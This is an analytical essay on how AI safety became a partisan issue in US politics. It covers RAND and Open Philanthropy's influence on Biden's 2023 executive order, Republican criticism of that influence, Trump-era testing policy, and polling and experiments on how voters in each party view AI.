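The Commerce Department was slow to put the duty into a formal rule. It ran a pilot survey in early 2024 and proposed a rule that September, according to Capital Brief, but had not finished it when Trump took office. A finished rule would have been harder to withdraw than the order.

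### How much RAND wrote

RAND, a research organisation, advised the White House on the order. Its head, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed a "key executive action" due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. People still disagree about how much of the text came from RAND.

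Politico's *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023) described RAND's influence on the order and the unease it caused inside RAND. Cruz relied on Politico's reporting when he wrote to Matheny in September 2024. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, he said that a senior RAND scientist and his colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4. A RAND spokesperson called the work initial recommendations for some provisions, and RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. These accounts can all be true, since Matheny could have stayed out of the drafting while his staff took part.

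Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, had made to a Senate panel in September 2023. The match is consistent with strong influence but doesn't show who persuaded whom. Alstott and Matheny had both worked in Biden's White House, and officials there may already have agreed with them.

The relationship looked worse because Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. Matheny also sat on a trust that helps oversee Anthropic. RAND said that it had reviewed his seat for conflicts of interest and that its rules stopped donors from influencing its findings.

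Cruz went further and called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. That was wrong, because the companies did not own or fund it. Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, finance it. It did have ties to both companies, since Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a $30 million grant.

Cruz also accused the administration of planning to decide what Americans could see and share. The order did list disinformation among AI's harms and call for labels on AI-generated content, but the reporting duty in section 4 gave officials no power over what a model could output. Cruz told Matheny that the order would let bureaucrats monitor every company developing or even considering an AI model, although the interim threshold excluded nearly all of those companies.

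### Staff and fellows in government

In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in government. The October 2023 Politico investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* found current and former fellows at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Others worked for two Democratic senators, Martin Heinrich and Richard Blumenthal, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Young's office said its fellow worked on biotechnology and had little to do with AI.

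The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits and universities pay for such staff. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said it was a conflict of interest for fellows to work on laws that their funders had a stake in. Horizon replied that it had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI and did not choose the offices where fellows worked.

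An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 complicates that reply. It said the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also welcomed ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. Open Philanthropy seems to have preferred people with that interest at the beginning, though Horizon may have dropped the preference by 2023.

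Cruz suspected that the administration was using the 1970 law to fill AI jobs with employees of big technology companies, and he demanded records from four agencies by 15 July 2024. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* gives the examples of Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who had paid for staff through their own philanthropy. These examples support a concern about rich donors, but not Cruz's suspicion about company employees. He was right that agencies did not have to report these appointments to the government's personnel office.

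The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) described how Matheny, while in the White House, used the law to bring in Ben Buchanan from a Georgetown University think tank that Matheny had founded and Open Philanthropy almost entirely funded. Buchanan worked on AI policy and helped design limits on selling advanced chips to China, which Anthropic also favoured. Georgetown paid his salary, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so Open Philanthropy did not bear the cost. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The newspaper acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them.

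### The AI Safety Institute and Paul Christiano

In November 2023 the Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute to develop tests for advanced models. It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency known for careful measurement and little political controversy.

Members of Congress from both parties complained within weeks. On 14 December six leaders of the House Science Committee, including its Republican chair, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, wrote to NIST about research grants it planned to award without an open competition. They also warned that AI safety researchers often failed to provide evidence for their claims. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* cited two anonymous sources who said RAND was one of the intended recipients. NIST replied that it was exploring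 a competitive process and had not made a decision.

Many of the advocates' harshest critics at this time were on the left. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written Biden's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on AI catastrophe "speculative science fiction". In another Politico article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, the Democratic senator Cory Booker said he was concerned about existential threats but thought the AI already sorting job applications was more pressing. Even Ted Lieu, who had signed the extinction-risk statement, wondered why the groups lobbying him never asked for laws against biased facial recognition. The advocates' best-known defender in the article was Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who accused those critics of bending every issue to fit "woke" politics.

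In April 2024 the department appointed Paul Christiano as the institute's head of AI safety. He had worked at OpenAI, where he helped develop the method of training chatbots on human feedback, and later founded a nonprofit for AI safety research. The link between his appointment and the advocates' concerns was clear from public information.

The Federalist, a conservative online magazine, responded that month with *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation*. The article said that effective altruists were infiltrating the government and that Christiano saw a "50/50" chance of AI causing human extinction. Christiano's published estimates from April 2023 were alarming, but neither was an even chance of extinction. He put the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%, and the chance that most people would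 die in that period at 20%.

The Federalist's writer also claimed that effective altruists held together a coalition of left-wing groups in the administration, and blamed that coalition for political bias in Google's Gemini chatbot. The quarrels of 2023 are strong evidence against the first claim, because many on the left saw effective altruists as rivals who were diverting attention from bias and discrimination, the same subjects that annoyed the writer.

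Moskovitz's donations were stronger support for the charge of taking sides. According to the article, he had spent more than $50 million to help elect Biden and later met him. The article called this "pay for play" but gave no evidence that the money bought any policy. Still, a conservative who learned that a major Democratic donor was also the field's largest funder had a reason to associate AI safety with Democrats, whatever the order contained.

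### How the order became a party issue

Conservatives attacked Biden's legal authority first. Two weeks after he signed the order, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, part of the Koch brothers' political network, demanded documents on why he had invoked emergency powers. In its announcement, *AFP Foundation Launches FOIA Investigation of Biden Overreach on AI* (2023), it called AI "a reality, not an emergency". In Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024), Rounds agreed that there was no national emergency and doubted that Congress had meant the Defense Production Act to be used this way. At a U.S. House hearing on "White House Overreach on AI" in March 2024, Republicans complained that Biden had regulated AI without permission from Congress.

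Trump attacked the order for a different reason. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, he promised to cancel it on his first day in office and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans also promised to repeal the order, which they said hindered innovation and imposed radical left-wing ideas on AI. Cruz made the complaint about censorship at length in his letter to RAND two months later. By the end of the year, he had also asked the Justice Department to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, should have registered as a foreign agent before lobbying in Washington, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024).

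The objections about censorship and left-wing ideas applied mainly to the order's passages on equity and disinformation, and hardly at all to reports on tests for bioweapons risks. Advocates had a say in section 4 but could not control what else went into the order. By seeking their policy through a large presidential order, they tied it to everything else Biden included.

After Trump revoked the order, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He argued that heavy regulation could kill the industry and that large companies sometimes ask for safety rules because the rules suit them. Fortune (2025) reported that in July he told a Washington audience that if Americans "regulate ourselves to death" they should blame their own leaders. Vance's case was mostly about competition and economic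 growth, and someone with those views could have made it even if Biden had never signed an order.

### David Sacks's accusations

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, attacked the advocates' money, allies and motives. In November 2025 he accused donors of manufacturing distrust of AI, based partly on a poll in which 83% of people in China and 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He took the gap as proof that "propaganda money" had worked. But the two countries also differ in their politics, media and economies, and the poll can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the donors' spending. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supported nonpartisan work and that leaders across the political spectrum recognised the risks.

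Sacks also accused Anthropic of scaring people to obtain regulation that would protect it from competition, and of keeping Democratic-aligned staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda". *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) reported that Sacks called the company "left-wing".

The claim about staff is the easiest to check, and it has some basis, since Anthropic hired people from Biden's administration. But according to Pirate Wires, most of Biden's senior AI staff went to universities and think tanks, and only some went into the industry. Hiring former officials is also common in lobbying, and it does not show whose agenda they pursue. Public First Action, which Anthropic helped fund, planned to support candidates from both parties.

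Amodei replied in October 2025 that AI policy should come before party politics, and listed areas where his company, Anthropic, agreed with Trump. Its position on chips also had Republican support. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana introduced a bill in 2025 to give American buyers priority for advanced chips, and he and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren jointly raised concerns about Nvidia's dealings with China. A Horizon fellow was working in Banks's office, which did not say whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

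The charge of regulatory capture is harder to settle. Anthropic could sincerely fear AI and still gain from regulation. To prove the charge, Sacks would need to identify a rule that Anthropic supported, show that it hurt competitors more than Anthropic, and show that safety didn't justify the difference.

Sacks was just as suspicious of conservative advocates. When Humans First, an advocacy group with conservative members, warned about AI, he described its campaign as a plot by effective altruists to turn the right against the industry. One member, who identified as both a conservative and an effective altruist, called this a misrepresentation. Because Sacks treated work with Democrats as partisan and work with conservatives as infiltration, advocates could not have avoided his criticism by choosing different allies.

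### The dispute among advocates

Advocates have made a more careful version of the charge against one another. In an online exchange in 2025, an author from the Center for AI Policy, which had drafted a federal bill on frontier models, called it "careless" to push for an order that only one party supported. The author thought advocates should have found Republicans to endorse the proposals publicly before the administration acted. If legislators refused, the author argued, advocates should have accepted that and kept a bill ready for a crisis, because going around Congress would predictably backfire.

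The author also thought the order offered little in return for this risk. Companies could report dangerous test results and still release their models. Any large reduction in danger therefore depended on further laws, which were harder to pass because the administration had acted without Congress.

Another participant blamed the insider work itself rather than any partisan instinct. Advocates had taken technocratic proposals to the people in power, who happened to be Democrats. When the administration began to adopt the proposals, that alone created lasting Republican opposition to a fairly neutral subject. On this view, advocates could have done nothing wrong and still have become identified with a party.

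A third participant defended the order, saying it had made safety tests at AI companies more visible and discussion of regulating how companies train models more acceptable. A company that must report its model's dangers also has a reason to reduce them, even if no law requires it to. The participant added that many people had expected that Congress would not act soon, which made a presidential order attractive to anyone who thought time was short.

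The defender doubted that Republican opposition would last, and pointed to Republican interest in protecting AI whistleblowers. The author from the Center for AI Policy, the order's sharpest critic in the exchange, largely agreed. Republican staff whom the author had met in 2025 were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks, and were waiting to learn Trump's position.

The author's central advice, to work with both parties, is sensible, but advocates had already tried some of it. Alstott said in April 2023 that he had sent a licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staff from both parties. It is harder to know what to do when one party controls the White House and offers to act. Seeking Republican endorsements takes time, and a president may not wait, which qualifies the author's claim that bipartisan advocacy is harmless.

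In 2026 Richard Ngo, a researcher formerly at OpenAI, widened the criticism by arguing that AI safety would be in a much better position if the field had taken a more principled, truth-seeking approach a decade earlier. For example, he thought people working on AI policy might then not have sided with the Democrats and put off Trump's supporters. One commenter disputed that the field was doing badly, citing bipartisan bills such as the FRONTIER Act and Trump's alarm about Anthropic's powerful Mythos model. The commenter also thought AI would become a party issue whatever advocates did.

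Ngo's description fits some of the evidence, since the field's largest donor gave heavily to Democrats and its best-known insiders served under a Democratic president. But it fits the evidence from Congress poorly. The senators whose offices had Horizon fellows in October 2023 were evenly divided between the parties, and by autumn 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans and six with Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner. The later count may partly reflect the Republican victories of 2024.

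### Whether Republicans would have helped in 2023

Some Republicans were willing to go further than Biden. In September 2023 Josh Hawley of Missouri and Blumenthal proposed licensing companies that develop advanced AI, a much stricter policy than requiring reports. That month Mitt Romney of Utah said testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Rounds and Young were working with the Democratic majority leader, Chuck Schumer, on AI legislation.

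Four interested senators could not pass a law on their own. A bill would also have had to pass the Republican-controlled House, which removed its speaker on 3 October 2023 and did not elect another until 25 October, five days before Biden signed the order. The advocates' choice of allies was probably a minor reason, among many, that Congress failed to pass an AI statute that autumn.

Getting a few Republicans to endorse the reporting duty would have been easier. Rounds was the obvious person to ask. He later objected to emergency powers, so he might have supported a voluntary version. But Biden needed the Defense Production Act to make reporting compulsory, and leading companies had already made voluntary safety promises to the White House that July. To win Rounds's support, advocates would have had to give up most of what the order added.

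In April 2024 two RAND researchers warned in a paper that a new president could overturn the order, and suggested that Congress consider more permanent laws. Cruz quoted the warning in his letter to Matheny, though he was more interested in what the paper said about content moderation.

### Whether the order hurt later bills

Some Republicans kept sponsoring AI safety bills after the order, which suggests that it had not made the subject untouchable for their party. In April 2024 Young and Marsha Blackburn joined two Democrats to introduce a bill that would have established the AI Safety Institute in law. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it that July, but Congress never passed it. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill requiring developers to submit their most advanced models for government evaluation.

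Republicans did not reject every AI policy Biden adopted, either. Days before leaving office, he signed another order to speed up data centre construction on federal land. Republicans told Bloomberg Government that parts of it matched their own goals (*GOP Sees Opportunity for Trump in Biden’s AI and Energy Order*, 2025). So their attitude to a Biden policy depended partly on what it did.

Cruz is the strongest evidence that working with the administration did harm. He used the order, RAND's role in it and the donors behind Horizon to portray AI safety as a Democratic project, and he became chair of the Senate Commerce Committee in January 2025. Without the order he would have had far less material. But he had long favoured light regulation of technology and would probably have opposed a compulsory safety law anyway, so the order may have made his opposition more vocal without changing his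 vote.

### What survived under Trump

Trump cancelled the compulsory part of the work but kept much of the testing.

| Biden-era measure | What happened under Trump |
|---|---|
| Compulsory reports on the largest models | Ended after he revoked the order |
| AI Safety Institute | Became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 |
| Voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | The renamed center announced testing partnerships with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 |
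| Biden's rule restricting exports of AI chips | Rescinded |

*Trump's AI policies sound oh so familiar* (Nusca, 2026) described the May agreements as part of a return to many Biden-era policies. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said that week that the government should test advanced models before release, "just like an FDA drug".

Sacks, who had by then left his official post, helped slow the plan. He told Trump that voluntary checks would act like a licensing system and that a later president could easily make them compulsory, according to a Politico story that Fortune (2026) cited. Trump postponed the order. The version he signed on 2 June cut the review period from 90 days to 30, The Record reported.

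*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) lets companies voluntarily give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify by testing their hacking abilities, whereas Biden initially relied on the amount of computing power. Trump brought back a milder form of oversight but kept the contrast between the parties by criticising the previous administration's "bureaucratic constraints" in the opening paragraph.

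The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found some of the order's tasks similar to those in Biden's. But it also noted a shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting computers from attack. Advocates who mainly feared that AI would escape human control therefore got less from the new order than those who feared cyberattacks. Trump still gave some attention to human control. Three days after the order, he signed a memorandum that told national security agencies to make sure their AI systems were "steerable, and controllable".

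Trump's administration once went beyond anything in Biden's reporting rules by requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. AI safety's association with Democrats had not stopped Republican officials from intervening once they saw a danger they cared about. Biden's appointees had left them an office that already tested models and had agreements with two leading companies, which probably saved time. But the new hacking abilities were alarming enough that Trump's officials might have built such an office themselves.

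## Whether AI safety would have become a party issue anyway

Politicians might have divided over AI safety whatever advocates did. There are four main explanations for such a split, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Advocates' alliances | Republicans cool on AI safety after advocates work with Biden, and more than they do on other AI subjects |
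| Party leaders' signals | Voters move after leaders take sides, and people who follow politics closely move furthest |
| Prominence | The parties move apart as AI gets more attention, whoever the advocates' allies are |
| Industry money | Officials who want or fear the money move away from their own voters |

The explanations overlap, since an alliance with a president may matter only because the president then takes a side in public, but they lead to different verdicts. If the alliances caused the split, other allies would have helped, whereas if prominence alone divides the parties, the most advocates could have done was delay the split by keeping quiet.

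### How climate change divided the parties

Many political scientists argue that issues become partisan among politicians first. In *Issue Evolution* (1989), Edward Carmines and James Stimson argued that the parties in Congress moved apart on civil rights around 1964 and that voters noticed and followed. John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) describes how this can happen. Most people don't have time to study policy, so they take cues from politicians they trust. People who follow the news therefore move in the same direction when leaders of both parties agree and move apart when those leaders disagree.

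Voters sometimes adopt a position before their party's leaders do. Eric Schickler showed in *Racial Realignment* (2016) that many northern Democrats supported civil rights by the 1940s, well before the party's national leaders did.

Climate change is one of the best-studied cases. Researchers compared when politicians and voters split along party lines. For politicians, they used the yearly scores that the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, gives members of Congress based on their votes. For voters, they used poll questions that Gallup and others had repeated for years. The parties in Congress already voted differently on the environment in the 1970s, and the gap grew sharply in the early 1990s. Voters split later. In the late 1990s, Democrats and Republicans were only a few points apart on whether the effects of global warming had begun, but by 2008 they were more than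 30 points apart.

Politicians moved first, but that doesn't prove voters followed them. Better evidence that they did comes from the autumn of 1997, when Bill Clinton's administration campaigned for action on climate change before the Kyoto treaty talks. Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans just before and just after the campaign. Overall opinion barely changed, but strong Democrats moved towards Clinton's view and strong Republicans did not.

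Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula later analysed decades of news coverage and found that it carried more messages about climate change from Democratic politicians than from Republican ones. Republican voters became more sceptical after the Democratic messages increased. If they are right, many Republicans were reacting against the Democrats as well as following their own party.

A Democratic endorsement could put Republicans off even while Republican leaders said little, which supports the critics of advocates' alliances. So does Frances Lee's finding that senators vote more along party lines once a president takes up a subject, even one with no obvious left or right side, because a success for the president hurts the other party. But this applies to presidents of both parties, so advocates who had worked as closely with a Republican president might have put off Democrats instead.

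The climate case can't rule out money as a cause, because fossil-fuel companies and conservative donors funded think tanks that disputed the science in the same years that Republican politicians turned against climate policy.

### What voters said about AI

In the summer of 2023, before Biden signed Executive Order 14110, Republicans were at least as worried about AI as Democrats. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported on a July survey of 1,001 people for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. About three in four respondents from each party believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race.

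Pew has the longest record of views on AI by party. It asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) found that Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats since 2021, but the gap had closed by June 2025. A year later, 52% of all adults were more concerned than excited, almost unchanged from 2025 (Pew Research Center, 2026).

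At the end of May 2026, YouGov (2026) found the parties close together on whether AI was advancing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a much wider gap in an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults conducted from 24 to 28 September.

| Poll | What people said | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, July 2023 | AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | About 75% | About 75% |
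| Anderson and Bishop, 2023 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 46% | 59% |
| Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% |
| YouGov, May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
| Labow, September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly in the US | 76% | 54% |

Republican concern fell nine points between 2023 and 2025, as critics of the alliances would expect, but Republicans may also have relaxed because their president was promoting AI. Biden's order and Trump's return both came between the two surveys, so the critics would need to show that Republicans changed their minds in 2024 rather than 2025. Most of the rise in concern among Democrats came too early for either explanation. It went from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, while a Democrat was president and ChatGPT was becoming famous.

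Trust in regulators seems to depend on who is in power. In March 2025, two months after Trump took office, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats were again more doubtful than Republicans in February 2026. Advocates' alliances seem unlikely to have caused this gap.

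The September 2026 result best fits the explanation based on leaders' signals. Company heads had called for a slowdown that month, and Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson had rejected it. The share of Republicans who said AI was moving too fast was then 12 points lower than in the YouGov poll four months earlier, while the share of Democrats was five points higher. The Republican drop is probably too large to be chance, but some of it may come from differences in how the two pollsters recruit people and worded the question.

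Voters in both parties still agreed on a lot. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important priority for the government, with similar shares in each party. The parties differed more over environmental harm and competition with countries such as China. Human control is easy to agree on because the question involved no tradeoff. But eight in ten voters still chose caution when Fox News asked them in December 2025 to choose between a careful approach and rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China, according to its *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

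Neither party had won the public's trust on the subject. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults thought Democrats would handle AI better, 21% thought Republicans would, and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters preferred their own party, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). If most voters had already seen AI safety as a Democratic cause, more would probably have named a party.

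The parties may still divide further as AI becomes more prominent. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, 2024) argues from a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians that parties' ability to exploit AI will depend on whom people see as its winners and losers. On that view, attention alone wouldn't divide the parties, but they would divide if, for example, one came to speak for workers who lose their jobs and the other for investors who gain.

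### Where officials divided

The sharpest dispute over AI among officials in 2025 was within the Republican Party. One side was what Anton Leicht, an analyst of AI politics, calls the "tech right", which includes David Sacks and is based in the White House and the Commerce Department. Its members gave Trump expertise and business contacts but brought him few voters, which Leicht thinks is why they got their way mainly on subjects the public ignored. The other side was populists such as Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon, who distrust large technology companies. Tech Brew (2025) reported that the populists were increasingly at odds with the party's Silicon Valley supporters, and that Senate Republicans were investigating AI companies over child safety.

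The populists won the fight over state AI laws. In May 2025 nearly every House Republican voted for the tax and budget bill that contained the ten-year ban on state regulation. One of them, Marjorie Taylor Greene, said afterwards that she hadn't known the ban was in it. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn agreed with Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter, on a five-year version, but backed out a day later and helped lead the effort to remove the ban from the bill.

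By the time senators voted on 1 July, the ban was clearly going to lose. Cruz himself voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep it, so the result of 99 to 1 exaggerates how much the senators agreed. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht attributes the ban's defeat to public opposition that no organisation had manufactured, voiced by Bannon and Blackburn. He later noted that the opponents had little in common beyond disliking the ban, and disagreed once the question became what to do instead.

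Climate policy is another reason not to read much into the vote. In July 1997 senators voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that set no limits for developing countries, yet the parties later moved far apart on climate.

Democratic leaders were slow to join the fight over state AI laws. In a poll for Demand Progress, a progressive group campaigning against Republican efforts to stop states from regulating AI, 56% of Democratic voters wanted their leaders in Congress to block those efforts. That week, in December 2025, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries avoided taking a position, saying the matter had not reached the leadership, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025). If he was still undecided, Democratic voters can't have been following him. They may have been reacting against Trump, much as Republicans seem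 to have reacted against Democrats on climate change.

Leicht also offers a reason why Sacks attacked AI safety advocates more than people who worried about jobs or children. Powerful Republicans shared the worries about jobs and children, so dismissing them would have started a fight inside the party. The safety advocates had no such allies. This supports a narrower criticism of them, that they had too few Republican allies rather than too many Democratic ones. But Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, had proposed licensing advanced AI in 2023, and Sacks attacked the advocates anyway.

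Republican leaders were less cautious about AI than Republican voters, as we would expect if money shaped the party's position. In September 2026, 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, while Trump was calling the case for a slowdown a hoax. But he could have held that view without any donations, because he also wanted economic growth and feared China. Money can also produce opposition in both parties, and may have done so when leading Democrats fought SB 1047. It may therefore be a better explanation of why bills fail than of why the parties disagree.

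Leicht doubts that the AI industry can buy Congress's support as cheaply as cryptocurrency companies did. The crypto companies' political fund, Fairshake, succeeded partly because few voters cared about cryptocurrency, so politicians lost nothing by giving in. But many voters care about AI's effects on jobs and children, and a candidate can win votes by complaining that big technology companies are attacking them.

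Republican and Democratic senators kept writing AI bills together after Biden's executive order on AI. In 2025 Chuck Grassley, a Republican, led a bipartisan group that proposed protections for AI whistleblowers. Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin proposed letting people sue AI developers over harm from their products. Hawley also worked with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, on a proposal to ban AI companions for children. The Take It Down Act, sponsored by Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, became law in May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images.

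These bills are evidence against the simplest version of the prominence explanation, because child safety and deepfakes got plenty of attention without dividing senators by party. They are weaker evidence about rules for frontier models, because senators risk little by proposing a bill they don't expect to pass, and the one bill that became law had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

### An experiment on politicizing AI

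*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), published by the economic research institute RFBerlin, reports a preregistered experiment on how people react when a politician takes up AI. The experiment ran from 10 October to 4 November 2024 with 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy.

Participants read either no speech or one of three short speeches by an invented politician about how AI and automation would affect the economy. The optimistic speech promised new jobs and policies to promote the technology. The pessimistic one warned of lost jobs and lower wages and promised to protect workers. The balanced one combined the two. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three matching petitions on Change.org.

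Without a speech, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how many percentage points each speech added or subtracted.

| Speech | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | -2.6 | -3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | -3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI makes people less willing to act, but their results support this only for the optimistic and balanced speeches. The pessimistic speech, the closest to a campaigner's warning, made people more likely to want intervention and no less willing to sign. Among people over 65, it raised willingness to sign by about seven points.

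Willingness to sign also dropped mainly in the United States, by about five points after either the optimistic or the balanced speech. In Germany and Italy the drop was between one and three points, too small to distinguish from no effect.

Battiston and colleagues also found that the speeches reduced polarization overall. Their measure is four times the share of people on the optimistic side multiplied by the share on the pessimistic side, which gives 1 when half the people are on each side and 0 when one side is empty. Polarization fell after the optimistic and balanced speeches and rose slightly after the pessimistic one. The optimistic speech mostly changed the views of pessimists, and the pessimistic speech those of optimists, so people moved towards each other. But the speeches increased polarization among some groups, including people over 65 and people whose jobs are highly exposed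 to AI.

The experiment can't show whether AI would divide Democrats from Republicans. None of the speakers had a party, and nobody read two politicians arguing. In the climate studies, party labels and open disagreement mattered most. The speeches were also about jobs, not extinction or dangerous models. Any effect on policy views had vanished when the researchers surveyed 2,991 participants again about two months later. Only about 3% of the original participants signed a petition on Change.org, and the researchers could not tell which speech each signer had read.

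The surveys do support one part of the leaders' explanation. Battiston and colleagues found that the main parties' election programmes and their leaders' Facebook posts contained very little about AI and automation. Voters in 2024 had heard little from leaders about AI that could have divided them.

### Whether advocates should seek attention

*Seductive Salience*, by Leicht, argues that advocates should avoid public attention when the policy they want requires precision. AI's effects are hard to see, so once the public cares about it, simple stories dominate the debate. Voters may blame AI for unemployment that has other causes, and support for regulation would then rise and fall with the economy. Politicians also tie AI to causes they already support. Bernie Sanders, for example, treats it as part of his campaign against corporate power.

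Leicht thinks this is especially bad for rules on frontier models, where a clumsy law could be worse than none. If a law made releasing models too difficult, companies might use their most powerful ones only internally, where the public has less say. He would rather see companies, officials and moderate advocates bargain in private. In 2025 he backed a deal that would give the industry federal preemption and give advocates safety rules for frontier models.

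He has two further objections to building a popular movement. First, its members would unite around a specific demand, but the right demand keeps changing as the technology does. If a movement had formed around pausing at the level of GPT-4, its demand would have been unworkable by 2025. Second, opponents could dismiss genuine public concern as the work of paid organisers. He believes the campaign against the ban on state laws succeeded because the ban's supporters could not plausibly dismiss it this way.

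That campaign is an awkward example for Leicht, because it was a victory for public pressure. He accepts this and argues that public attention works well for stopping a policy but badly for designing one. He also accepts that some policies, such as large payments to people who lose their jobs to AI, can't pass without public attention.

The main reply is that companies have no reason to bargain unless they fear something worse. They can spend heavily to block any law they dislike, and few voters will notice if the subject is obscure. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper found more generally that business lobbies do best when the public isn't paying attention. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise people over jobs and children to create demand for laws that would also reduce larger risks.

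Leicht calls the reply rational, but argues that companies should compromise early because an angry public will eventually demand much harsher rules. Quiet bargaining then depends on a believable threat of public anger, which someone has to maintain. Leicht thinks AI will become a prominent issue without advocates' help, in which case they can leave the campaigning to others. If he is wrong, companies can wait instead of compromising.

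Another objection, which Leicht says keeps him up at night, is that his plan would undemocratically delay the public's say on a technology that affects everyone. He answers that elected representatives should have a chance to find a solution first, and that voters can judge it at the next election.

The record so far doesn't clearly favour either quiet work or loud campaigning. Advocates worked mostly quietly on Biden's order, but the order became a party issue within months. California's SB 53 came out of an expert group and passed with votes from both parties, but Newsom had set up that group only after a loud campaign for SB 1047. In New York, the industry fund Leading the Future made Alex Bores its first target over the RAISE Act, and it was still spending against him in 2026, after the governor had negotiated a milder version. Other legislators could reasonably conclude that a compromise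 would not protect them.

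## Choices that drew little scrutiny

Critics have written far more about SB 1047 and Biden's order than about the choices that advocates made quietly or never announced. Four properties make a choice easy to review. Critics can read a choice that is public, and they know whom to question or blame if it has named authors. A dated result gives them an occasion to write. Dean Ball published his explanation of SB 1047's failure the day after Newsom's veto, and Kohler and Klaus published their lessons eight days later. A party label attracts readers who care little about AI but want to know which party got something wrong.

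The table gives each choice one point for every property it has and half a point for every property it partly has.

| Choice | Public | Named authors | Dated result | Party label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 campaign | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | 3.5 |
| Pause letter | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| Work with the Biden administration | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Extinction-risk statement | Yes | Yes | No | No | 2 |
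| Relying on company commitments | Yes | Partly | No | No | 1.5 |
| Fellowships in Congress | Partly | Yes | No | No | 1.5 |
| Chip export controls | Partly | Partly | No | No | 1 |
| Not recruiting Republican sponsors early | No | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| Waiting before speaking publicly | No | No | No | No | 0 |

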